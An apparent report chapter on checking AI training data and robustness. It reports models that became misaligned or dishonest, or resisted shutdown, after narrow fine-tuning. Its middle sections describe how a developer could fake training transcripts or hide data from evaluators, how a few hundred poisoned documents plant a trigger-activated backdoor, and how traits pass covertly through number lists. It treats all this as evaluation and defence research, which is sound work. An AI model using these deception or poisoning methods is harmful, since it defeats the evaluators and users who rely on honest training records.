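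A company may disclose little about its data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, includes 20 questions about data, and OpenAI received a point for only one. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It got no points for the size of the data, its languages, its main sources or the instructions to the people who produced some of it. Its statement that processing included "rigorous filtering" was too vague to earn a point. OpenAI named no financially independent organisation with direct access to the data.

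A score of zero means that a company did not publish enough, and the data itself may be excellent. Companies have reasons for secrecy, such as competition and contracts with publishers. An evaluator with confidential access could check the data without making it public, and OpenAI's 2026 agreement with Apollo Research allows access to training data where it is relevant. But the evaluator usually has only the developer's word that the model was trained on those files.

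### Checking that the data shown is the data used

A dishonest developer could show the evaluator a clean dataset and train on another. The most direct check would be to repeat the whole training run, which would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper check based on a training transcript. The transcript contains the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The developer has to prepare for the check before training starts:

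1. The developer computes a fingerprint of every training example, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the example. It combines the fingerprints with a random number of its own to get a seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one example would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same run.
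3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. The evaluator recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order.
5. The evaluator tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the examples that the developer claims it had just used.
6. The evaluator retrains a few segments between checkpoints and compares the results. They should nearly match, although small hardware differences prevent an exact match.

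Step 5 relies on the fact that models remember recent examples best. Choi and colleagues measure this as follows:

memorisation of an example = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

If a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.2 on text it has never seen and 2.9 on a training page, its memorisation of that page is 0.3, the difference between the two. On average, this value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the page, then slowly declines. Testing 1% of the examples is enough to see the pattern. The group estimates that its new tests would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining.

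The group tried to deceive its own tests, mainly using GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters.

| Deception | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs to hide the data from one of them | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of examples from before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth out such a jump | No peak in memorisation where there should be one |
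| Claiming examples that the model never trained on | Too many examples with low memorisation |
| Adding secret examples to one segment | A jump in the weights, which retraining confirmed, but nothing in the memorisation test |

Secret additions are the hardest to detect because the evaluator can't test for memories of examples it doesn't know about. In the experiments, adding ordinary web text equal to 50% of a segment caused a visible jump in the weights, as did adding computer code equal to 5%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection. Their GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If the developer hid data in one of them without causing a jump, an evaluator who retrained two at random would have an 11% chance of finding it and would use 11% of the original run's compute.

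The method also requires the evaluator to have the developer's confidential data, code and weights, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. The largest model in the main experiments had about a billion parameters. Memorisation became clearer as models grew but looked weaker near the end of training. Developers might find new ways to deceive evaluators, such as misreporting how strongly each example changes the weights. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim to prove anything about a developer determined to cheat.

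The method also does not work for reinforcement learning. The agent generates its own examples as it acts, so nobody can fingerprint them before training. For the cleaning robot, a transcript could cover the floor photographs but not the trial runs in which it learned to mop. An evaluator would have to rely on the developer's logs of those runs.

An evaluator who arrives after training can still retrain segments if the checkpoints exist, but can't gain the protection of fixing the order in advance. If developers gave an evaluator the fingerprints before each run, the evaluator could later confirm that the files it searches are the ones the developer registered. This check would not reveal unregistered files, and even the full method cannot rule out a small batch of deliberately harmful examples.

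## Training data that looks clean but changes behaviour

A small batch of examples can change the behaviour of a model trained on billions of words. Some harmful examples look bad but are too rare to find by reading a sample. Others look merely careless, and some look like plain lists of numbers.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input. A cleaning robot with a backdoor might work well for months, then break its safety rules when its camera picks up a certain phrase on a poster.

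*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the largest trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to respond to a trigger with gibberish, a harmless stand-in for worse behaviour.

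The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters likewise learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

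Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so other backdoors may need more than 250 documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do before releasing a model. Still, a developer's assurance that 99.99% of its data is clean would mean little if the number of bad documents matters more than their share.

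If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, an evaluator who reads a random sample of n documents has about a (1 − 0.000025)ⁿ chance of seeing no poisoned ones.

| Documents read | Chance that none is poisoned |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78% |
| 50,000 | 29% |
| 120,000 | 5% |

Reading 120,000 documents at one minute each would take 2,000 hours. The evaluator would also have to recognise the poisoned ones, which is easy when they contain gibberish but not in the examples below.

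### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in many areas after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing like this. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

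An experienced programmer would notice that the code was insecure, but would probably expect it only to make the model worse at programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the wider change in behaviour did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

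Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Other datasets affect smaller models too. When Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice, every model became misaligned (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026).

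Even harmless data can cause misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, about as often as models fine-tuned on deliberately malicious code in earlier studies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, because minor properties of the data, such as answer length, can strongly affect the result. This makes emergent misalignment hard to predict from a dataset's topic, but the misaligned answers can still cause harm when they occur.

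*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in a commercial model, where Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching Claude Opus 4.7 business skills had made it more dishonest. The problem came to light after deployment, and Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

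In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated it, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining 10,000 answers. After fine-tuning, the student was more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

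Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they had started training from different random weights. They also gave a theoretical reason. If teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical increase in those cases.

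| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

These were small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and the group tried many training settings to see whether any transfer was possible. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and usually disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights of one small model, so researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs.

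To find out what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. Where frequencies carry the preference, an evaluator could read every list and find nothing wrong, because the pattern exists only across the whole dataset.

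### Predicting effects from the data

Reading a whole dataset may not reveal how it will change a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but cause unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a frontier language model was right 86% of the time. The datasets from the search had only about 150 examples each, so volume was not the main difficulty. But the search favoured datasets whose effects AI models had failed to predict, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

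An evaluator could therefore ask a strong model to predict side effects and use its answers to decide what to test. The 86% figure probably overstates how well this would work, since real datasets do not come with a short list of possible effects.

Other methods examine how a model processes the data before training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes one that predicted unintended bias and unsafe behaviour in three models, using about 20% of the computing time needed to fine-tune and test them. However, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that, for number lists, the model's activations showed no evidence of the hidden animal, which would defeat many auditing techniques. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to recover a prompt that could have produced the data. If the recovered prompt mentioned a love of owls, the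 evaluator would know to test for that preference.

### Tracing the data to the model that produced it

For text written by AI, provenance records should also include the model and version that generated it, the instructions that model was given, and any base model it shares with the model being trained. If the cleaning robot's developer used a chatbot to write 10,000 practice instructions, an evaluator could test the chatbot for unwanted traits and check whether it is related to the robot's model.

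Recording this information takes little effort if the developer does it while creating the data, but reconstructing it later may be impossible. The records also can't identify which models wrote AI-generated text copied from the web, and they depend on the developer's honesty. Using a teacher model from a different family than the student reduces the risk of subliminal learning but does not remove it.

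Records of who wrote the training text can also miss a teacher model's influence. In one common training method, the student model writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probability of each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed to the student this way too, so evaluators need records of every model that scored the training text. They should also check how the teacher was trained. In one experiment, the teacher passed on much less of its bias when its training documents stated the preference at the start instead of the end, even though the teacher was about as biased in both cases.

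### Training with and without a data source

Evaluators can test what a data source does most directly by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing their behaviour. For fine-tuning data, keeping the prompts and replacing the suspect answers with good ones may give a better comparison. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of them, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment in the controls was close to zero, so the bad answers caused it, rather than the prompts or the fine-tuning itself.

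Testing each source by leaving it out takes at least one extra training run per source. With ten sources, that means ten runs, and leaving out every possible pair takes another 45. Repeating runs with different random seeds adds more, but a single comparison could mislead, as with the three models that became misaligned in only one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs.

Evaluators can save money by training small models, but small models may not react to the data as large ones do. The poisoning results were similar across sizes, whereas insecure code had a consistent effect only on the largest open models. A comparison can also miss a backdoor if nobody tests the trigger.

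### Estimating the influence of each example

Influence estimation, which CUPID used to rank robot demonstrations, can also help find the training examples behind a language model's bad behaviour. Training on an example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and another direction would make the bad behaviour more likely. A simple influence score measures how closely the two directions agree:

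influence score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The vector a is the push from the example, and b is the direction of the bad behaviour. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In a toy model with two weights, a push of (4, 3) and a bad direction of (3, 4) give a score of 24/25, or 0.96. Influence functions refine this score by also accounting for the curvature of the model's error as the weights change.

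Paulo and colleagues tested such scores on a model fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

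The influence scores contained information, but removing the most influential examples left most of the problem in place. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full dataset, and even the low-influence examples produced a misaligned model. Influence estimation may work better when the harmful examples are a minority. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports small subsets with a disproportionate effect in a real dataset used to train models after pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text).

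The evaluator needs the training data and white-box access to the model. Scores from one model worked less well on another, so the evaluator can't simply calculate them on a cheaper model. To check its scores, Paulo's group retrained the model 12 times for each filtering experiment. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

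The evaluator must also know which behaviour to trace. Influence estimation could help explain why the cleaning robot sprays water at sockets, but only after someone has seen it do so.

### Testing behaviour after each stage

Tests after each stage of training can reveal a change in behaviour before anyone knows its cause. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every five steps while fine-tuning on insecure code and compared each one with a model trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared in seven runs, usually late in training. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the task on average, so the developer could have avoided the problem by stopping early. In one run, the model had learned only 75% by that point.

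Monitoring should continue after a developer applies a fix. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a training method that discourages changes to certain features inside the model. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned under prolonged training.

A single misalignment rate can hide important differences between models. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates could differ substantially in eight behaviours, including deception, dangerous content and flattery. They compared each model with its own earlier version and excluded questions from the subject of the fine-tuning. They also measured separately whether the model still answered competently, because a model that had merely become confused might otherwise count as misaligned.

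The test set has 3,202 questions, with ten answers to each open-ended one. Running it after every stage takes computing time and requires access to the checkpoints. Testing a few behaviours frequently takes less computing time but will miss changes in other behaviours.

Even a thorough test will probably miss behaviour that depends on a trigger. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some treatments for emergent misalignment only hide it, leaving models that pass standard tests but misbehave in particular contexts. Evaluators should vary the standing instructions and include prompts that resemble the training data, though they can't try every trigger phrase.

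### Filtering data before training

Developers can also remove unwanted material before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used less dangerous questions as a proxy for this knowledge.

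One version of the filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list, then used a small trained model to decide which of these to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation. On questions that the models could not answer by comparing multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

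Critics of filtering worry that it removes useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline on general tests, but their word list flagged 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training. The more careful second stage removed only 4.96%, so nearly half of the flagged documents passed it. The researchers admit that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not measure.

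In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. When they tested this on medical knowledge, token filtering reduced that knowledge as much as document filtering did, but the models lost less of their other abilities. The method also worked better on larger models. With filtering, the largest model needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine.

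Removal is also incomplete. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. The fine-tuning result is also less reassuring against a determined attacker, because someone who can run a few hundred steps can usually run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training text would be harder.

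Filtering seems better at removing knowledge than at changing how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suspect that a model learns specific facts from a few documents but can develop a tendency such as rudeness without relying on any particular document. A topic filter would also let through the number lists that pass on a preference for owls.

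A filter can miss some poisoned documents and still prevent an attack. If it removed 90% of 250 poisoned documents, the remaining 25 would be well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though an attacker could plant more. An evaluator can estimate the removal rate by adding harmless, marked test documents to a copy of the data and counting how many the filter removes. The estimate applies only to documents like the test ones, so the evaluator should include some that look ordinary.

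## Performance on inputs unlike the training data

Training data covers only the places and cases that somebody collected, however carefully the developer filters it. The cleaning robot learned from photographs of offices, but a hospital will have different floors, lighting and rules about what counts as rubbish. An evaluator can test for such distribution shift using only questions and answers.

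### Three forms of shift

Let x be an input, such as a photograph of a floor, and y the right answer, such as "wood". Training data comes from a probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each input occurs with each answer. This distribution can change in three standard ways.

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the inputs | P(y given x), the right answer for each input | The new office has dimmer lamps |
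| Label shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y), what each kind of floor looks like | Most floors in the new building are wood |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right answer for the same input | Possibly the inputs | A half-full cup is rubbish in one company and somebody's drink in another |

Each kind of shift also needs a different remedy. Label shift can be corrected with arithmetic alone if someone knows the new label frequencies. Suppose the robot learned from equal numbers of wood and vinyl floors, and gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing vinyl. In a building where 90% of the floors are wood, the odds of vinyl change from 60:40 to (60 × 10):(40 × 90), so the chance falls to 14%. Covariate shift usually calls for more varied training data. Concept shift requires somebody to tell the robot the new rule, so more photographs from the old office won't help. A move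 to a new building will probably involve all three.

These changes happen without anyone intending them. An adversary instead searches for inputs that make a particular system fail, such as a pattern on a poster that makes the robot mistake wood for vinyl. An evaluator wants to know how often the robot fails under natural shift, but whether an attacker could find and use a failing input at all. A robot that fails on one pattern in a billion may be very reliable in ordinary offices and still be unsafe near an attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves attacks out of its reliability measures and counts only natural variation and accidental faults.

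### When an average hides a weak group

Suppose the robot chooses the right step in 98% of rooms with dry floors and 68% of rooms with wet ones. If 90% of the rooms are dry, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. In a building where half the rooms are wet, its accuracy drops to 83%.

Its worst-group performance, the score on the group where it does worst, is 68% in both buildings. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, no mixture of dry and wet rooms can push the overall score below that. A second robot shows why an evaluator might prefer this number to the average:

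| | Dry rooms | Wet rooms | Nine tenths dry | Half dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 98% | 68% | 95% | 83% |
| Robot B | 93% | 88% | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, so it would favour robot A. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) favours B. It solves this problem:

min over θ of ( max over Q in U of L(θ, Q) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, U is a set of input distributions the system might be used on, and L(θ, Q) is the model's average loss on inputs from distribution Q. The inner part finds the distribution in U on which the average loss is highest, and the outer part chooses the weights that minimize this worst-case loss.

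The difficulty is choosing U. If it contains every distribution close to the training data, the method may prepare the robot for implausible buildings at the expense of real ones. Group DRO restricts U to mixtures of groups that the developer has defined, such as dry and wet rooms. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, and the problem becomes:

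min over θ of ( max over g of L(θ, group g) )

A model often performs poorly on some groups of inputs because it has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on most of the training data but isn't part of the task. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model could learn that any animal on grass is a cow.

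Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three tasks with such patterns. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, putting most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The second task was recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. The third was judging whether one sentence follows from another, where words like "never" usually signalled a contradiction. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

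| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, standard settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds and hardly at all on the other tasks. Large networks can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Stopping training early prevents this, but without group DRO it sharply reduced accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, to 6.7%. Combining early stopping with group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to four points.

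An evaluator can measure worst-group performance without knowing how the developer trained the model, but needs enough examples of each group. A score of 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way with 50 wet rooms, and about 4 points with 500. If the evaluator compares dozens of small groups, one of them will probably score badly by chance, so the worst group is worth retesting on new examples before reporting the result. The bigger limitation is that the evaluator can only measure performance on groups that someone has thought of.

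### How researchers build shift tests

The easiest way to build a distribution shift test is to alter an existing test set. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 alterations, including fog and random noise, to a test set of small photographs, and ImageNet-C applies visual corruptions to ImageNet. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added, so the original labels remain valid. However, simulated fog may not look much like real fog.

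ImageNetV2 is a test set of new photographs that researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models still scored substantially lower on it than on the original test because of small differences in how people gathered the pictures.

WILDS collects ten datasets with distribution shifts that arose in the real world. In one, models learn to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and are then tested on images from 2016 to 2018. They are scored on their accuracy in the region of the world where they perform worst. Other datasets test whether models recognise animals photographed by cameras in new locations, or tumours in tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data.

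Such benchmarks have also exposed weak research. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), comparing 14 training methods under the same conditions in a suite called DomainBed showed that their reported gains came largely from inconsistent testing.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that standard distribution-shift tests are no longer hard enough for large models, possibly because the models saw similar images during pretraining.

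### Accuracy on the line

Evaluators could skip most shift tests if a system's accuracy on data like its training data reliably predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The best evidence for such a link comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, tested each on both kinds of data, and plotted one accuracy against the other.

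For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The group used a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line then has the form:

probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(old accuracy) + b

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model that scores 84% on familiar inputs would score 69% on the shifted ones, and a model that scores 97.7% would score 93%. Every model loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. A line of this form explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite images.

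Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged in accuracy at the new hospital from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For small photographs with random noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation, though this rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. In their mathematical model, the line can also fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

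Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are sometimes less accurate under distribution shift. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this for the hospital tissue data and for four of five other datasets. Wrong labels can contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found this inverse relationship for satellite images when the models had fitted wrong labels in the training data, but not when the labels were clean or training stopped early.

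Models that do better on ordinary test data can also do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on some groups of examples within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program to find such groups, described in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They applied it to chest X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training images. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 X-rays but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

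The group used separate models to choose the subset and to check it, which guards against finding a negative correlation only because the program searched for one. Randomly chosen subsets kept their positive correlation. The size of the hidden group varied a lot and was only 6% in a dataset of drawings and photographs. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the line is an artifact of benchmarks that leave out the harmful shifts in spurious correlations they were supposed to test.

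The line is therefore useful for comparing similar models on a shift that researchers have already studied. But it's a poor reason to skip testing a particular robot in a particular hospital, because nobody knows beforehand whether that hospital will be an exception.

### Robots in slightly different rooms

Current robot models can score highly on a benchmark and still do much worse when its tasks are changed. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Many such models succeed on more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks such as picking up a can of soup. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks, one at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models they tested.

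| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of objects, extra objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

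The original scores differ by only three points, but if an owner moved the camera, one robot would be somewhat useful and another almost useless.

Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm because the models mostly ignored them, which is worrying. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell to nearly zero, and the models still tended to reach for the original object. A shift test should therefore include some changes that should alter the robot's behaviour and some that shouldn't.

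Changes can also make each other worse. If two changes did not interact, the success rate with both would be:

(rate with the first change × rate with the second) / rate with neither

For OpenVLA-OFT with a moved camera and a noisy image, this gives 59.7 × 76.7 / 97.1, or about 47%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes and found that the model consistently did worse than this calculation predicts, so testing changes one at a time makes a robot look safer than it is.

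Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional, more varied demonstrations raised its success rate from 67.9% to 79.5% on the altered tasks, and from 55.6% to 92.8% when only the camera changed. But the demonstrations came from the same software that generates the test's alterations, so a moved camera was no longer a distribution shift for this model. It still succeeded only 30.3% of the time when the arm started in a new position.

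Results from 2026 are better, though the gap remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% under changed lighting, but 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting position.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) adds three levels of severity. As errors in the reported position of the robot's hand grew, one model's success rate fell from 59.5% to 33.5% and then 16.5%. But success rose from 72% to 81.5% as the number of distracting objects increased. A task that testers consider harder may be easier for the model, so running only the most severe level could miss the worst result. All these tests take place in simulation, and a real office changes in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

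### Agents with altered instructions and tools

Language models that work with software can also meet unfamiliar inputs. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of office work in banking, consulting and law, and on Toolathlon, whose tasks use several software applications. The researchers altered the user's request, the written procedure, the notes from earlier work or the description of a tool by removing necessary information, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. The tasks remained solvable, though an agent sometimes had to ask for the missing information.

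| Model | APEX-Agents, original | Altered | Toolathlon, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of the ten models on the original office tasks but lost nearly half of that score. More capable models generally lost less, but with only ten models the trend was too weak to be statistically significant. Each benchmark had only 25 original tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

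Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy on altered tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. By this measure, Kimi-K3 would be the most robust model on office work, at 0.98, despite its low score. An evaluator should report both the ratio and the score, because a system that fails most tasks in both versions can still have a ratio near 1. Rabanser and colleagues also measured reliability more broadly in 15 models, including consistency between runs, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

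Changes that are hard to notice can lower performance the most. Xu and colleagues found that for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. A tool with a false description still runs and produces no error message, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing tool.

Trivial edits can change which model looks best. In *Brittlebench* (2026), dropping common words such as "the" from questions produced a model ranking that had a correlation of 0.80 with the original. The correlation was 0.93 when the prompts included worked examples.

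### Whether the system notices

A robot that fails in an unfamiliar room does less harm if it recognises the problem and stops. Evaluators can measure how well its confidence reflects its accuracy, whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, and whether it declines to act when it should.

A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration error, a tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes. Suppose the cleaning robot takes 100 steps in an office and 100 in a factory:

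| Reported confidence | Steps in each place | Right in the office | Right in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 20 |

In the office, the calibration error is zero. In the factory, the robot is right on 70% of its confident steps and 50% of its other steps, so the error is 0.6 × (95 − 70) + 0.4 × (70 − 50) = 23 percentage points.

A robot that always reports 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time has no calibration error, but its owner can't tell from its confidence which steps to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination. They take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence.

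Out-of-distribution detection is the separate task of deciding whether an input is of a familiar kind. The detector is usually another program that runs beside the model. Its usefulness depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of the rooms a robot enters are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. In 10,000 rooms it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so the robot's owner may start ignoring all of them.

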